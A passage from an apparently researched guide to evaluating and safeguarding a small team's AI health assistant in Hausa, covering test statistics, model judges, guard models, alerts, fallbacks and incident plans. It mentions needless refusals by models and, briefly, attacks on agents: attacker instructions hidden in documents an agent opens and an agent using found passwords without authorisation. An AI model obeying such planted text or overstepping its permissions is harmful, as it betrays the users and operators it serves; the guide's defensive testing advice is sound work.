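If the assistant tells the grandmother to try honey, the team can ask the model to restate her message in English to see whether it understood the Hausa. The team can then check whether the instructions list a sinking chest as a danger sign, and whether a filter removed a warning from the reply. It should try adding a line to the instructions before fine-tuning again, because the first takes minutes and the second takes days.

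After each fix, the team should rerun all the prompts, because the fix may have broken something else. For example, an instruction to be careful about breathing problems could make the assistant send every child with a cold to a clinic. The team should also set some prompts aside until the final build. If it keeps making fixes until all 600 prompts pass, the perfect score will partly reflect how closely the product has been fitted to those prompts.

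### What a clean result proves

Even if a system passes every test, its true failure rate may not be zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with no failures. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With one failure in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with two, to about 2.1%.

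The 1% limit applies only to cases like those tested. The Hausa assistant answers 20,000 messages a week, so even if the 300 prompts were a random sample of all messages, it could still give up to 200 dangerous answers a week. The team would need about 3,000 tests with no dangerous answers to support a claim of fewer than 20 a week.

Testing only emergencies gives a team much stronger evidence about them for the same effort. If 200 of the 20,000 weekly messages describe an emergency, passing all 300 emergency tests supports the claim that the system misses fewer than about two emergencies a week. These tests provide no evidence about wrong doses or leaked messages.

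The tests also have to be independent. If the team writes 100 situations in three language versions each, it gets 300 answers, but a model that misses a danger sign in one version will often miss it in the others. It is therefore safer to use 100 for *n*, which gives a limit of 3%. The same limit applies if the team held back only 100 of the emergency prompts while it was fixing the system. No formula corrects for situations that nobody thought of, so the result depends on how well the writers know the users.

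### Cheap checks first

The three versions of 600 prompts produce 1,800 answers per build, too many for people to read every time. Ireri and colleagues recommend tiered testing, in which small models handle most of the material and pass only the difficult cases to expensive ones. A product team can add an even cheaper tier of ordinary code, which can check whether a reply is empty, is in the wrong language or contains a dose. If the assistant sends a fixed signal whenever it recognises an emergency, code can also check all 900 emergency answers for that signal in seconds. A person still has to read the wording, because the assistant could send the signal but tell the user to wait.

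A model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, can then sort the remaining answers into clear passes, clear failures and doubtful cases. People read the failures, the doubtful cases and a random sample of the passes. Without that sample, nobody would see the failures that the cheaper checks missed. For the release build, people should read every emergency answer.

A small team can run a model locally for less money by storing its parameters in fewer bits. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits, a form of quantisation, cuts the memory for a model with 30 billion parameters from about 60 gigabytes to 15, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. A 2-bit format halves that but distorts the model more. Rounding can change the model's answers, so the team has to test the format it will give users.

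Even with such formats, models of up to about 70 billion parameters are more realistic for consumer hardware than the largest open models. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a machine for a 70-billion-parameter model costs $4,500 to $9,000. They also suggest that consumer hardware can run "frontier-class" open models in these formats, which is too optimistic for the largest models they name. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and would need about 168 gigabytes even at 2 bits.

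### When to trust a model judge

A team can trust a model judge in a low-resource language only after comparing it with human graders in that language, and researchers often skip this step. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 studies that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight never compared the judge with human grades or other reference answers, including three that graded low-resource languages. Another study used its judge in five languages but checked it only in English. The only sub-Saharan African languages in the 33 studies were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, so none of the studies tested how well a judge reads Hausa.

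Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, did only slightly better than GPT-4.1 in Hausa. Akinode and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 matched the native speakers' verdict on 70% of Hausa answers, compared with 76% for Gemini and 74% for Claude. In Swahili, GPT-4.1 did best, with 80%. A judge that works well in one African language may therefore be a poor choice for another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends checking both the judge and the way it is prompted separately for each language.

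A model judge's consistency is weak evidence of its accuracy. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a model judge marked passages in AI-generated stories and sorted them by type. On Hausa stories, the passages it marked in repeated runs matched each other with a score of 82 out of 100. Compared with passages marked by people, it scored 8 for exact matches and 20 with partial credit for overlaps. Some of the gap reflects the difficulty of the task, since the people also disagreed with one another a good deal. But a team that ran the judge three times and got the same result might easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

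Model judges did better in some studies. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, found that the average of three model judges agreed with the average of three people about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, at around 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested safety in South Asian languages and had 18 bilingual annotators check 3,000 answers, a 5% sample balanced across languages, models and types of harm. After correction for chance, GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.63 across languages. The differences between these studies probably come from the task as much as the language. Averaging three judges cancels some of their individual mistakes, and grammar may be easier to grade than safety.

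The correction for chance matters because most answers in a safety test are harmless. Suppose two Hausa speakers grade 200 answers and find 20 dangerous. A judge that labeled every answer safe would match their grades 90% of the time without catching any dangerous ones. A judge that caught 12 of the 20 and wrongly flagged eight harmless answers would match their grades on 184 of the 200 answers, or 92%, despite missing 40% of the dangerous ones.

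Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by subtracting it from the observed agreement and dividing the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends such measures because raw agreement makes judges look more consistent than they are. The share of dangerous answers missed is even more useful to the Hausa team than kappa.

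Missed failures also raise the upper limit that a team can put on its system's failure rate. If the judge misses 40% of failures, 300 answers all marked clean support a limit of about 1.7% instead of 1%.

The team can check a judge in an afternoon or two:

1. Collect about 200 answers across the three language versions, including at least 60 dangerous ones. Faulty early builds will supply some, and the nurse can write the rest.
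2. Have two Hausa speakers grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settle their disagreements with the nurse.
3. Run the judge, then count the dangerous answers it missed and the harmless ones it flagged, separately for each language version.
4. Repeat the check whenever the judge, its instructions or the labels change.

Even a judge that caught all 60 dangerous answers could still miss up to 5% of similar ones, by the same 3/*n* rule. Natural mistakes may also be harder to spot than ones the nurse wrote on purpose.

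The judge should come from a different maker than the model under test, since Kumar warned the panel that similar models can share and amplify each other's biases. A vote among several judges can't replace the human check, because *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree* found that models don't share a definition of safety. It also found that judges are better suited to clear surface signals than to answers that depend on context. The Hausa team could therefore use a judge that has passed its check to see whether a reply mentions going to a clinic, but people should decide whether the advice is medically right and whether a worried grandmother would understand it.

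### What the test costs

Running 600 prompts in three languages on each of four builds would produce 7,200 exchanges. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 7.2 million tokens, which would cost $72 at $10 per million. Ireri and colleagues give $10 as the minimum price for output from leading commercial models in early 2026, and less expensive models are available. Testing an open-weight model on a rented chip might cost even less. At 500 tokens a second, the job would take four hours and cost about $8 at $2 an hour.

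Labour costs more. The best published evidence on local pay comes from Akinode and colleagues, who paid native speakers working in their own countries $0.50 per translated prompt, $0.20 per graded answer and $0.40 to correct a prompt that mixed languages. The researchers agreed these rates with the annotators. If grading takes two minutes per answer, $0.20 works out at $6 an hour, but graders should be paid more for longer medical answers, which would take more time.

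The budget below assumes that two people grade 200 answers from each of the first three builds. For the release build, they grade all 900 emergency answers and 100 others.

| Item | Quantity | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in standard Hausa | 600 | $0.50 | $300 |
| Versions in the Sokoto dialect | 600 | $0.50 | $300 |
| Versions mixing Hausa and English | 600 | $0.40 | $240 |
| Running four builds | 7.2 million tokens | $10 per million | $72 |
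| Model judge | 10 million tokens | $10 per million | $100 |
| Grading three early builds | 1,200 grades | $0.20 | $240 |
| Grading the release build | 2,000 grades | $0.20 | $400 |
| **Total** | | | **$1,652** |

Nearly 90% of the total goes to paying people. With tiered testing, grading costs $640, compared with $2,880 if two people graded all 7,200 answers. The table leaves out the nurse's time, which would be about 30 hours to decide the right response to 600 prompts at three minutes each. It also uses the same cost for writing a new prompt as for translating one, which may be too low. A team with only $300 could drop the dialect and mixed versions at first, write 150 emergency prompts itself and pay two people to grade the answers.

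Ireri and colleagues give a much more discouraging figure, calculating that a project using 50 million output tokens at $10 per million could cost $6,000 a month. At that price, 50 million tokens cost $500. Their footnote cites only the home page of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and doesn't show the calculation. Extra models and input tokens can't explain the gap, because the paper excludes both from its figure. Since $6,000 is exactly 12 times $500, they may have confused a yearly cost with a monthly one, though this is a guess. A bill of $6,000 a month would require 600 million output tokens, more than 80 times what the Hausa team needs for its whole test.

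Broad tests can still be expensive. Dias warns that API access for an evaluation can cost thousands of dollars. In 2022, Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) compared 30 models on 42 kinds of task, measuring qualities such as accuracy, bias and toxicity. This took roughly 12 billion tokens, $38,000 in API fees and 19,500 hours of GPU time. HELM was designed to compare general-purpose models, but a team with one product in one main language can learn more about its own users from 600 well-chosen prompts.

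### Open tools for running tests

A spreadsheet and a short script can handle 600 prompts, but free tools make it easier to repeat a test exactly. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is open-source software for teams with a Python programmer. The programmer supplies the prompts, the steps for getting an answer and the scoring rule, and Inspect runs the test and keeps a record. The scoring rule can be ordinary code, a model judge or both, so Inspect suits tiered testing. Ireri and colleagues also recommend ControlArena, from the same institute, for testing agents. They caution that neither tool provides the missing languages or local data.

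Moonshot, an open-source tool from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, suits a team that prefers menus to code. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to connect a product, pick a ready-made test, choose the number of prompts and start the run. Moonshot then grades the product from A to E. The kit's example, a test for leaks of sensitive data, uses GPT-4o as a judge, so the team also needs a paid OpenAI account. For a product in Hausa, the reliability of the grade would depend on how well GPT-4o understands Hausa.

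The ready-made tests also fit African products poorly. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists tests for four of the five risks in IMDA's guide, but none for biased decisions. The benchmark the guide recommends for undesirable content reflects Western norms, and those for Singapore and Southeast Asia were still in development in January 2026. IMDA names no public benchmark for data leaks or biased decisions, because both depend too much on the individual product. Teams working in Swahili can use the prompts from the institutes' joint test, which the institutes published in Moonshot's public repository.

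Inspect is probably the better choice for the Hausa team because the team will test four builds and needs its own prompts and rules. Moonshot is useful for a quick first look or for a client who wants a recognisable report. Teams may also get another option for red teaming, since Humane Intelligence announced in February 2026 that it would release its software under an open-source licence later that year.

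### The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark

Small teams can now also start from a public collection of African-language tests. In March 2026, GSMA and Zindi, the data science network, launched a competition for prompts that make language models misbehave in African languages. It ran until 19 April with a prize pool of $5,000, according to iAfrica. The 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts, and GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* describes how the organisers reduced these to 4,216 validated tests. They removed duplicates and near-duplicates, had several model judges score each attempt on a 20-point scale, and kept only those that consistently produced the same failure.

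Swahili accounts for 33.4% of the tests, Hausa for 21.6%, Yoruba for 14.1% and Igbo for 9.3%, with smaller shares for Zulu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan. These eight languages make up 95% of the tests, and GSMA does not explain the other 5%. The largest categories of harm are harmful instructions (14.5%), illegal activity (13.0%), misinformation (9.3%) and cybersecurity (9.3%). Unsafe medical advice follows at 7.7%, then bias or discrimination (7.0%), violence (6.3%) and hate or harassment (6.1%).

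The Hausa team would find about 900 tests in its language. If the categories are spread evenly across languages, about 70 of these tests concern unsafe medical advice, a useful addition to the team's own 60 misuse prompts. The prize pool was about $1.20 per validated test, so the competition collected material cheaply, although most participants probably earned little or nothing.

In this benchmark, models judged which attempts counted as real failures, and the evidence on Hausa suggests that they misjudged some. A native speaker should read each test before the team relies on it. The organisers also kept only prompts that had already made a model fail, so the tests are much harder than ordinary use, and a 10% failure rate on them does not mean that 10% of users get dangerous answers. The tests also focus on deliberate attempts to cause failure, while the worst harm in the Hausa team's case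 begins with an honest question from a frightened parent.

A team also can't look up which model did best, because the organisers published no scores or failure rates for any model, as tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* points out. The team can still run the Hausa tests on its two leading candidates and compare the results. This is best done soon, because model makers can train on public tests, which would make a high score less meaningful.

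## Which protections can a small team run once people use the system?

Tests before release cover only the situations someone thought to include, so a team also needs protections that act on real messages. For the invented Hausa health assistant, the cheapest protections limit what the product can do, while the expensive ones require a person to review text.

### Limits on topics, sources and users

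A narrower product has fewer ways to fail. The Hausa team can limit its assistant to symptoms, pregnancy, vaccines and clinics, and have it decline everything else, including questions about doses. This stops most casual misuse and takes a few hours to write and test. Models sometimes fail to follow instructions, so ordinary code that blocks any reply containing a number next to "mg" is a more reliable way to enforce the limit on doses, though it won't catch a dose spelled out in words. A mother who gets no answer may turn to an unrestricted chatbot, so whenever the assistant declines a question, it should refer her to someone who can help, such as a pharmacist.

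A team can reduce invented facts by having the model answer from vetted documents. The team collects health leaflets that its nurse has approved. Software finds the passages related to each question and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer only from them. Checking 200 pages at five minutes each would take the nurse about 17 hours, and she would have to recheck them whenever medical guidance changed. The method fails when the search misses the right leaflet, perhaps because a user writes in the Sokoto dialect, or when the model adds something that isn't in the leaflet. For emergencies, the assistant can send a fixed message that the nurse has written.

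Access control limits who can use the product and who can see its records. A daily cap on messages per phone number stops a scammer from producing thousands of texts and costs almost nothing. But it can cut off a health worker who asks questions for a whole village, so the team needs a way to raise the cap. Requiring identity documents would stop more abuse but would deter people with questions about HIV. Each staff member needs a separate account that gives access only to the records their job requires. This protection fails if staff share passwords or if accounts stay open after someone leaves.

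### How well guard models work in African languages

A guard model checks a user's message, the assistant's reply or both. Depending on the result, the product can block the message, add a warning or alert a person. The computing is cheap, since even 100,000 messages a week average about ten a minute.

Most open guard models do badly in African languages. Azime and colleagues had them label prompts in ten of these languages as safe or unsafe, and nearly half of the guards had an F1 score of 53.1 or less. A general-purpose model, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, averaged 90.6.

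Abdullahi and colleagues also tested whether eight guards can tell that a conversation breaks a set of rules. The table shows the guards' F1 scores. Some guards apply rules that the developer writes, while the others use fixed categories of harm.

| Guard model | Applies the developer's rules | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
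| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Yes | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Yes | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Yes | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| CultureGuard 8B | No | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| PolyGuard 7B | No | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | No | 37 | 2 | 1 |

Most guards with fixed categories scored poorly even in English, probably in part because their makers did not design them to apply custom rules. The best candidate for the Hausa team is OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, with its rules in English. The larger version did worse in every column, so paying for a bigger guard may not help.

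Smaller guard models cost less to run, but there is little evidence of how well they work in Hausa. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes open-weight guards with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. Their training data include Hausa and six other African languages, but the paper gives no results for any of these languages. The developers normally used a second model to check that translated harmful prompts had kept their meaning. In an Amharic trial, that model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks had found accurate, so the developers stopped using it for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. The quality of the Hausa training text is therefore uncertain.

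HaloGuard's results elsewhere are also a reason for caution. In a multilingual comparison, the smaller version wrongly flagged 22% of harmless prompts in English and 68.5% in Indic languages. The paper attributes the Indic result to a low share of harmful examples in the training data (29%). But by its own figures, the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25%), and the guard wrongly flagged only 22.5% of harmless prompts in those languages. Teams in South Asia could also try the guard in *IndicGuard* (2026), which has 4 billion parameters and covers ten Indic languages and English.

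In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained even smaller guards on 13 languages, including Swahili, and relied on similarities between languages to cover 100. They tested Hausa only with machine-translated prompts. Azime and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter guard on African languages and describe it as competitive with models up to 30 times larger, but the model in their main comparison, ShieldGemma 9B, averaged only 53.1.

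### Why a guard can miss an emergency

Most guards check for harmful requests, but the harm the Hausa team ranked highest begins with an innocent question. HaloGuard's written policy lists crisis support and general medical information as harmless, so a guard that applied it perfectly would raise no alert when a mother described her baby struggling to breathe. To detect emergencies, the team has to turn the nurse's list of danger signs into rules for a guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard, then test the guard on the emergency prompts the team wrote before release.

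The guard should read the recent conversation, because people often describe an emergency over several messages. HaloGuard's developers divide long text into overlapping sections and flag the whole text if any section looks unsafe. This stops an attacker from hiding a request behind pages of harmless text, but it adds false alarms. If a guard wrongly flagged 3% of safe sections and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 11% of safe texts with four sections.

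A general-purpose model accessed through an API can also act as a guard, but its own safeguards may prevent it from returning a usable verdict. When Azime and colleagues tried Gemini 3.8 Flash as a judge, it returned no usable verdict for 36% of harmful prompts in African languages, compared with 5% in English. The product should treat a missing verdict as an alert.

### How many staff hours the alerts take

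Earlier examples counted each user's weekly question as one message. If a question takes five messages to settle, the invented assistant receives 100,000 messages a week. Suppose 200 of these (0.2%) describe an emergency or ask for something harmful. A guard that catches 80% of them finds 160, but if it also wrongly flags 3% of the other 99,800 messages, it adds 2,994 false alarms. Staff would then have 3,154 alerts to read each week, or about 105 hours of work at two minutes each.

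Only about one alert in 20 would be real. When real cases are rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real cases, which is known as the base-rate problem. Benchmark scores don't reveal this problem because about half of the prompts in a test such as AfriGuard are unsafe. This guard would have an F1 of about 87 on a test with that balance, but only about 10 on the Hausa team's messages.

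The team can't spare 105 hours a week, which is more than two and a half full-time jobs. The assumed 3% may also be too low. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) found that a small Qwen3Guard model flagged 40–50% of harmless but difficult cases in ten languages, including replies that argued against hate speech. Ordinary health questions should be easier, but if the guard wrongly flagged 22% of them, HaloGuard's rate on English prompts, the alerts would take about 740 hours a week.

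The timing of the alerts is also a problem. The 3,154 alerts average 19 an hour, which is 38 minutes of work every hour. If evening traffic were twice the average, alerts would arrive faster than one person could read them, and a real emergency would wait behind false alarms. A nurse who works 40 hours a week is also off duty for more than three-quarters of the week.

The team can reduce the work by narrowing the trigger or adding a step before the nurse sees an alert. All the rates in this table are invented.

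| Design | Dangerous messages that reach staff | Dangerous messages missed | Alerts | Staff hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 160 | 40 | 3,154 | 105 |
| Narrower trigger: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 120 | 80 | 619 | 21 |
| Second automatic check: keeps 90% of real alerts and 20% of false ones | 144 | 56 | 743 | 25 |
| Question to the user: keeps 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 144 | 56 | 294 | 10 |

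The narrower trigger saves 84 hours but misses twice as many dangerous messages. Some guards have a setting for this trade-off. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that treats controversial cases as unsafe and a loose mode that treats them as safe. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports almost the same average F1 for the two modes of Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version on a multilingual test (85.0 and 84.9). The choice of mode may therefore mostly change which mistakes the guard makes, not how well it performs overall.

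A second automatic check misses fewer real cases than the narrower trigger, but it helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the guard. Asking the user a plain question, such as whether the baby can drink, saves the most staff time, but it fails when the user has run out of data or returned the phone to its owner. The assistant should therefore first send every flagged user the list of danger signs and advise going to a clinic if any apply, then ask its question. Thousands of people would get an unnecessary warning, but nobody in danger would have to answer a question before getting the advice.

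This last design suits a four-person team best. Alerts that mention convulsions or trouble breathing should go to the top of the nurse's list, whatever time they arrived. She should also see the user's own words, because if the assistant misunderstood them, its summary could repeat the mistake.

### Finding what the alerts miss

Nobody gets an alert about the 40 dangerous messages that the guard misses. Staff doing random checks would have to read about 2,400 unflagged messages to find one. The team can learn more by sending its own test emergencies through the live product. Twenty a day would check the model, the guard and the nurse's phone together, as long as the nurse can tell tests from real cases after she has confirmed the alert. These tests show when something has broken, but they don't reveal kinds of emergency that the team hasn't thought of.

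Logs help the team explain a failure afterwards. For each exchange, the Hausa team should record the time, the product version, the passages the model received, the guard's verdict and when the nurse confirmed any alert. Storage costs almost nothing, since a week of text takes about 200 megabytes at two kilobytes a message. The main danger is that the log leaks. The team can replace phone numbers with random codes, store the list matching codes to numbers separately, and delete message text after 30 days unless it belongs to an open case. Names and villages may still appear in the text, so only the nurse and one engineer should have access to it.

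The team should also count refusals each week, since a sudden change may mean that an update has altered the model's behaviour. Azime and colleagues released a small refusal detector with an F1 above 90 in African languages. But their data paired every harmful request with a refusal and every harmless one with an answer, so the detector could have scored well by classifying the requests alone. Before using it, the Hausa team should test it on needless refusals, the kind that matter most to its users.

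Complaints can reveal harms that no automatic check covers, such as a rude answer or a wasted journey. Users need a simple way to reach a person, such as a button, a voice message or a missed call that staff return. A phone number on a clinic wall lets people who have never used the assistant complain too. Answering complaints might take a few hours a week. The channel fails if nobody replies. It also misses bad advice that users don't realise was wrong, though the team can partly make up for that by asking a few users each week what happened after they followed the advice.

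### When the power or the connection fails

Gao and colleagues cite an engineering standard, IEC 61508, which defines a safe system as one that "functions correctly or fails in a predictable manner". For a small team, this means deciding in advance what users will see when each part stops working. The plan can't depend on the nurse, who may be asleep or offline.

The user's connection is the part most likely to fail. When someone first registers, the assistant can send the danger signs and the phone numbers of nearby clinics, so the user can read them offline in the chat history. If a message has waited six hours for a signal, the assistant should first say that it arrived late, then repeat the emergency advice and ask how the child is now.

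A small guard can run without an internet connection. The smaller CREST model has 279 million parameters, or about 0.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on many phones. If the team built an app, the guard could trigger a stored warning. It couldn't answer questions, and the team would have to train it to recognise emergencies in Hausa.

If the guard on the server crashes, the assistant should never keep running without it. It can fall back to the nurse's prewritten answers, which are less helpful but safer. The nurse's phone can send an automatic signal every minute, so that the assistant doesn't promise a call when she is offline. If the whole server loses power, an automatic reply hosted by a different company can still direct people to a clinic. When power returns, the system should resend every alert that nobody confirmed.

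The team also needs a switch that turns the assistant off when there is a fault the team can't fix quickly. The switch should work from a phone and shouldn't run on the server it controls. Anyone on the team should be able to use it, but turning the assistant back on should take two people. Turning off the whole assistant takes a source of advice away from 20,000 people, so a separate switch for each topic is also useful. The switch is most likely to fail because nobody has tried it for months, or because staff are afraid to use it without permission.

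### Limits on agents

Agents need further limits. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that checking a user's message isn't enough to secure an agent, because many failures start later. For example, a document that the agent opens may contain instructions from an attacker, or the agent may use a password it finds on the system to do something nobody authorised.

The team should give an agent only the tools it needs, with the narrowest permissions that work. An agent that books clinic visits needs to see free appointments but not medical histories. The team should keep passwords in separate software that carries out approved requests, so the model can't read them. HaloGuard's developers plant fake secrets in a test agent's environment and search its answers for those exact strings. A small team can copy this check with little effort. Tight permissions take engineering time and make the agent less useful,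 and they fail when someone widens them during a rushed repair and forgets to change them back.

A person should approve payments but may not be able to read every one. At 30 seconds per payment, the hypothetical cooperative that pays 20,000 farmers $150 each would need 167 hours of review, and a tired reviewer would soon approve everything. The reviewer should instead check the total and every account number that has changed since the last payout, comparing the changed numbers with the farmers' original records rather than the agent's summary. If 1% have changed, those 200 checks take 100 minutes.

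The cooperative can also send the first 200 payments, confirm that the farmers received them, and then release the rest. If the agent had mixed up the accounts, the cooperative could lose at most $30,000, compared with $3 million if it paid everyone at once. The payment company should enforce the limit, because an agent could ignore one that exists only in its instructions. Each payment also needs a unique number, so that an agent retrying after a lost connection doesn't pay the same farmer twice.

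For medical records, the agent should propose changes for a staff member to accept or reject. The system should keep the old entry so that staff can undo a mistake. When the connection drops, the agent should save its proposals and wait, even if that delays the work.

### A one-page incident plan

During an incident, a small team has little time to work out who does what. The invented Hausa team could print this plan and keep it beside each person's desk:

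| Question | Plan |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Advice that may have hurt someone, an urgent message that nobody saw, a leak of private messages, or an action that nobody approved |
| Who decides? | The nurse on medical questions and the lead engineer on everything else, each with a named deputy. Anyone may switch the assistant off first and explain later. |
| What happens in the first hour? | Switch off the affected topic or the whole assistant, contact anyone still in danger, and start a written timeline. |
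| Who is told? | Affected users, partner clinics and the funder. If private data leaked, the team also checks its legal duty to tell the data protection authority, which in Nigeria can mean within 72 hours. |
| What is kept? | The conversation, model version, instructions, settings, guard verdicts and alert times. The engineer copies these before any repair and pauses their automatic deletion. |
| Who reports a model fault? | The lead engineer, within two working days |
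| When does service return? | After the team has added the failure to its tests, rerun them all, and two people have agreed |

Before reporting a fault to the base model's maker, the engineer should try the same question on the original, unmodified model. If the fault appears only in the fine-tuned version, the team probably caused it. If the original model fails too, the report should include:

- the exact version and settings
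- the question in Hausa with an English translation
- the answer the model gave and the answer it should have given
- how many times the engineer tried the question and how often the model failed

The engineer should rewrite the question so that it doesn't expose a real user. If the question reliably produces dangerous instructions, the engineer should report it to the maker's private security contact rather than on a public forum. Even if the maker fixes the fault in the next version, the Hausa team still has to protect users of the copy it already runs.

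## In what order should safety work be done as a product develops?

A four-person team can't write 600 test prompts, build a guard, answer alerts and rehearse an incident plan at once. Some of this work is pointless until the product has users, and some is very hard to add once it has 20,000. The order below has five stages: design, a prototype that only staff and paid testers use, a closed pilot with invited users, a supervised launch in which people check the system's answers closely, and wide release.

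### Choices that are expensive to reverse

The first choice is whether to use AI at all. *Manage*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to weigh a system's risks against its benefits, because AI may be the wrong solution. The *AI Evidence Playbook*, from J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials, suggests comparing AI with alternatives that don't use it. For the invented Hausa health assistant, one alternative is to send every new mother a recorded list of danger signs. The recording can't answer questions, but it avoids the risk of misreading them.

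Gaps in consent are hard to fix later because consent covers only what the team told people at the time. If users agreed only to receive health advice, the team has to ask again before it trains a model on their messages. If 30% of 20,000 users then agreed, the team would have to leave out the messages of the other 14,000. Deleting messages it had already trained on would not remove their influence on the model, so the team would have to go back to an earlier version. The team should therefore ask for consent to give advice and consent to reuse messages separately from the start, and treat no answer as a refusal.

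A team that changes its base model has to repeat its tests. In the earlier testing budget, the Hausa team could reuse its $840 of prompts but would have to spend the other $812 again and redo any fine-tuning. The choice of hosting determines who holds the records. A team that moves from a foreign API to its own server can't be sure that every old copy has been deleted, but if it moves the other way, it still controls the records on its old server. A team that is unsure should therefore start with its own server if it can afford one.

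The team must also choose whether the AI decides or only advises. Starting with advice keeps the choice open, because a clinic that lets software sort patients and dismisses the staff who used to do it can't easily go back. *How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026) reports that Intelehealth, a telemedicine non-profit, had doctors review most of its AI-generated diagnoses and treatment recommendations until recently, and has begun to use model judges trained on those reviews. Intelehealth treats the number of corrections that doctors make as a sign of quality. A low number can also mean that the doctors have stopped reading, so a team that relies on this measure should add a few known errors to the material under review and check whether the doctors catch them.

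### Harm avoided per hour of work

For everything else, a team can rank tasks by the harm it expects each to prevent per hour of work. To estimate this, it multiplies the number of harmful events per week by the share the task would prevent and by a weight for seriousness, then divides by the hours the task takes.

The table applies this to the Hausa assistant at full size, with 20 dangerous answers and 20 lost alerts a week. Lost alerts, which ranked below dangerous advice, count half as much. All the figures are invented.

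| Task | Events a week | Share prevented | Weight | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add danger signs to the instructions and retest | 12 | 50% | 1 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Make the nurse's phone confirm alerts | 20 | 90% | 0.5 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Block doses with ordinary code | 4 | 75% | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tune for the Sokoto dialect | 4 | 50% | 1 | 80 | 0.025 |

The estimates are rough, and an error of a factor of two could reorder the top three tasks. The fourth would still rank below them, because it scores 20 times lower than the third. The team should recalculate the scores after each fix, since a task loses value when another has already prevented part of the same harm.

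The low score for the dialect shows a flaw in the rule. If 2,000 of the users write in the Sokoto dialect, four dangerous answers a week is one per 500 of them, compared with one per 1,125 other users. The dialect's users face more than twice the risk, yet the rule would leave them until last because they are few and expensive to help. The rule also undervalues work that prevents nothing by itself. Logs score zero, but the team can't fill in the column for events without them.

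A minimum that the team never trades away corrects for both problems. For the Hausa assistant it might be:

- Users know that they are talking to a machine and have agreed to how the team uses their messages.
- Anyone who describes a danger sign gets advice to go to a clinic, even when the nurse is offline.
- Staff can see what the assistant answered and can switch it off.
- Users can reach a person to complain.
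- Every change goes through the tests again before users see it.
- No group gets a service that the team knows to be much more dangerous for them.

Until the assistant handles the Sokoto dialect well enough, the last item would mean giving users who speak it the nurse's prewritten answers. This is a worse service than other users get, but it is safer than giving them the model's guesses.

Tattle's *Functional AI Safety* (2026), from an Indian group that works on online harms, also argues for starting with basics. It recommends limiting the length of conversations, having a second model review each answer, and keeping records of what the system said, which many applications still lack. It compares this to cybersecurity, where most teams do the few things that deal with 80% of the risk, though that figure is a rule of thumb. If a health product limits conversation length, the last message before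 the cut-off should say where to find a clinic, in case the user was still describing an emergency.

### The four-level framework

The published framework closest to these teams' work comes from the Agency Fund, which supports non-profits, together with J-PAL and the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Abrol, Chia and colleagues, in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, set out four levels of evaluation, each broader than the one before. Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) adds a minimum for each:

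| Level | Question | Main parts of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the system perform as intended? | 30–50 test items, at least one safety measure, expert review, and a pass mark before deployment |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and come back? | Automatic records of use, conversations with users, and a comparison of two versions |
| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel and do? | One behavioural measure, a short survey, a check outside the product, and one early sign of harm |
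| 4. Impact | Does it improve health, income or learning? | A comparison with people who don't have the product, using one or a few fixed versions |

The first minimum, 50 test items, is too low for a health product. Even if the product passes all 50, its failure rate could still be about 6% by the 3/*n* rule. At that rate, if 200 users described an emergency to the Hausa assistant each week, it would miss about 12 of them. Under the playbook, teams also set the pass mark with "product and business owners", who usually want to launch, so a small team should give its nurse a veto.

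The early sign of harm appears only at level 3, after a level that measures whether people return. Return visits are an ambiguous measure for a health assistant, since a mother whose baby has recovered has no reason to come back. The playbook recommends managing risk at every level, but a busy team will probably do only the listed minimum. From the first day of its pilot, the Hausa team should track a sign of harm, such as the number of users who waited at home with a danger sign.

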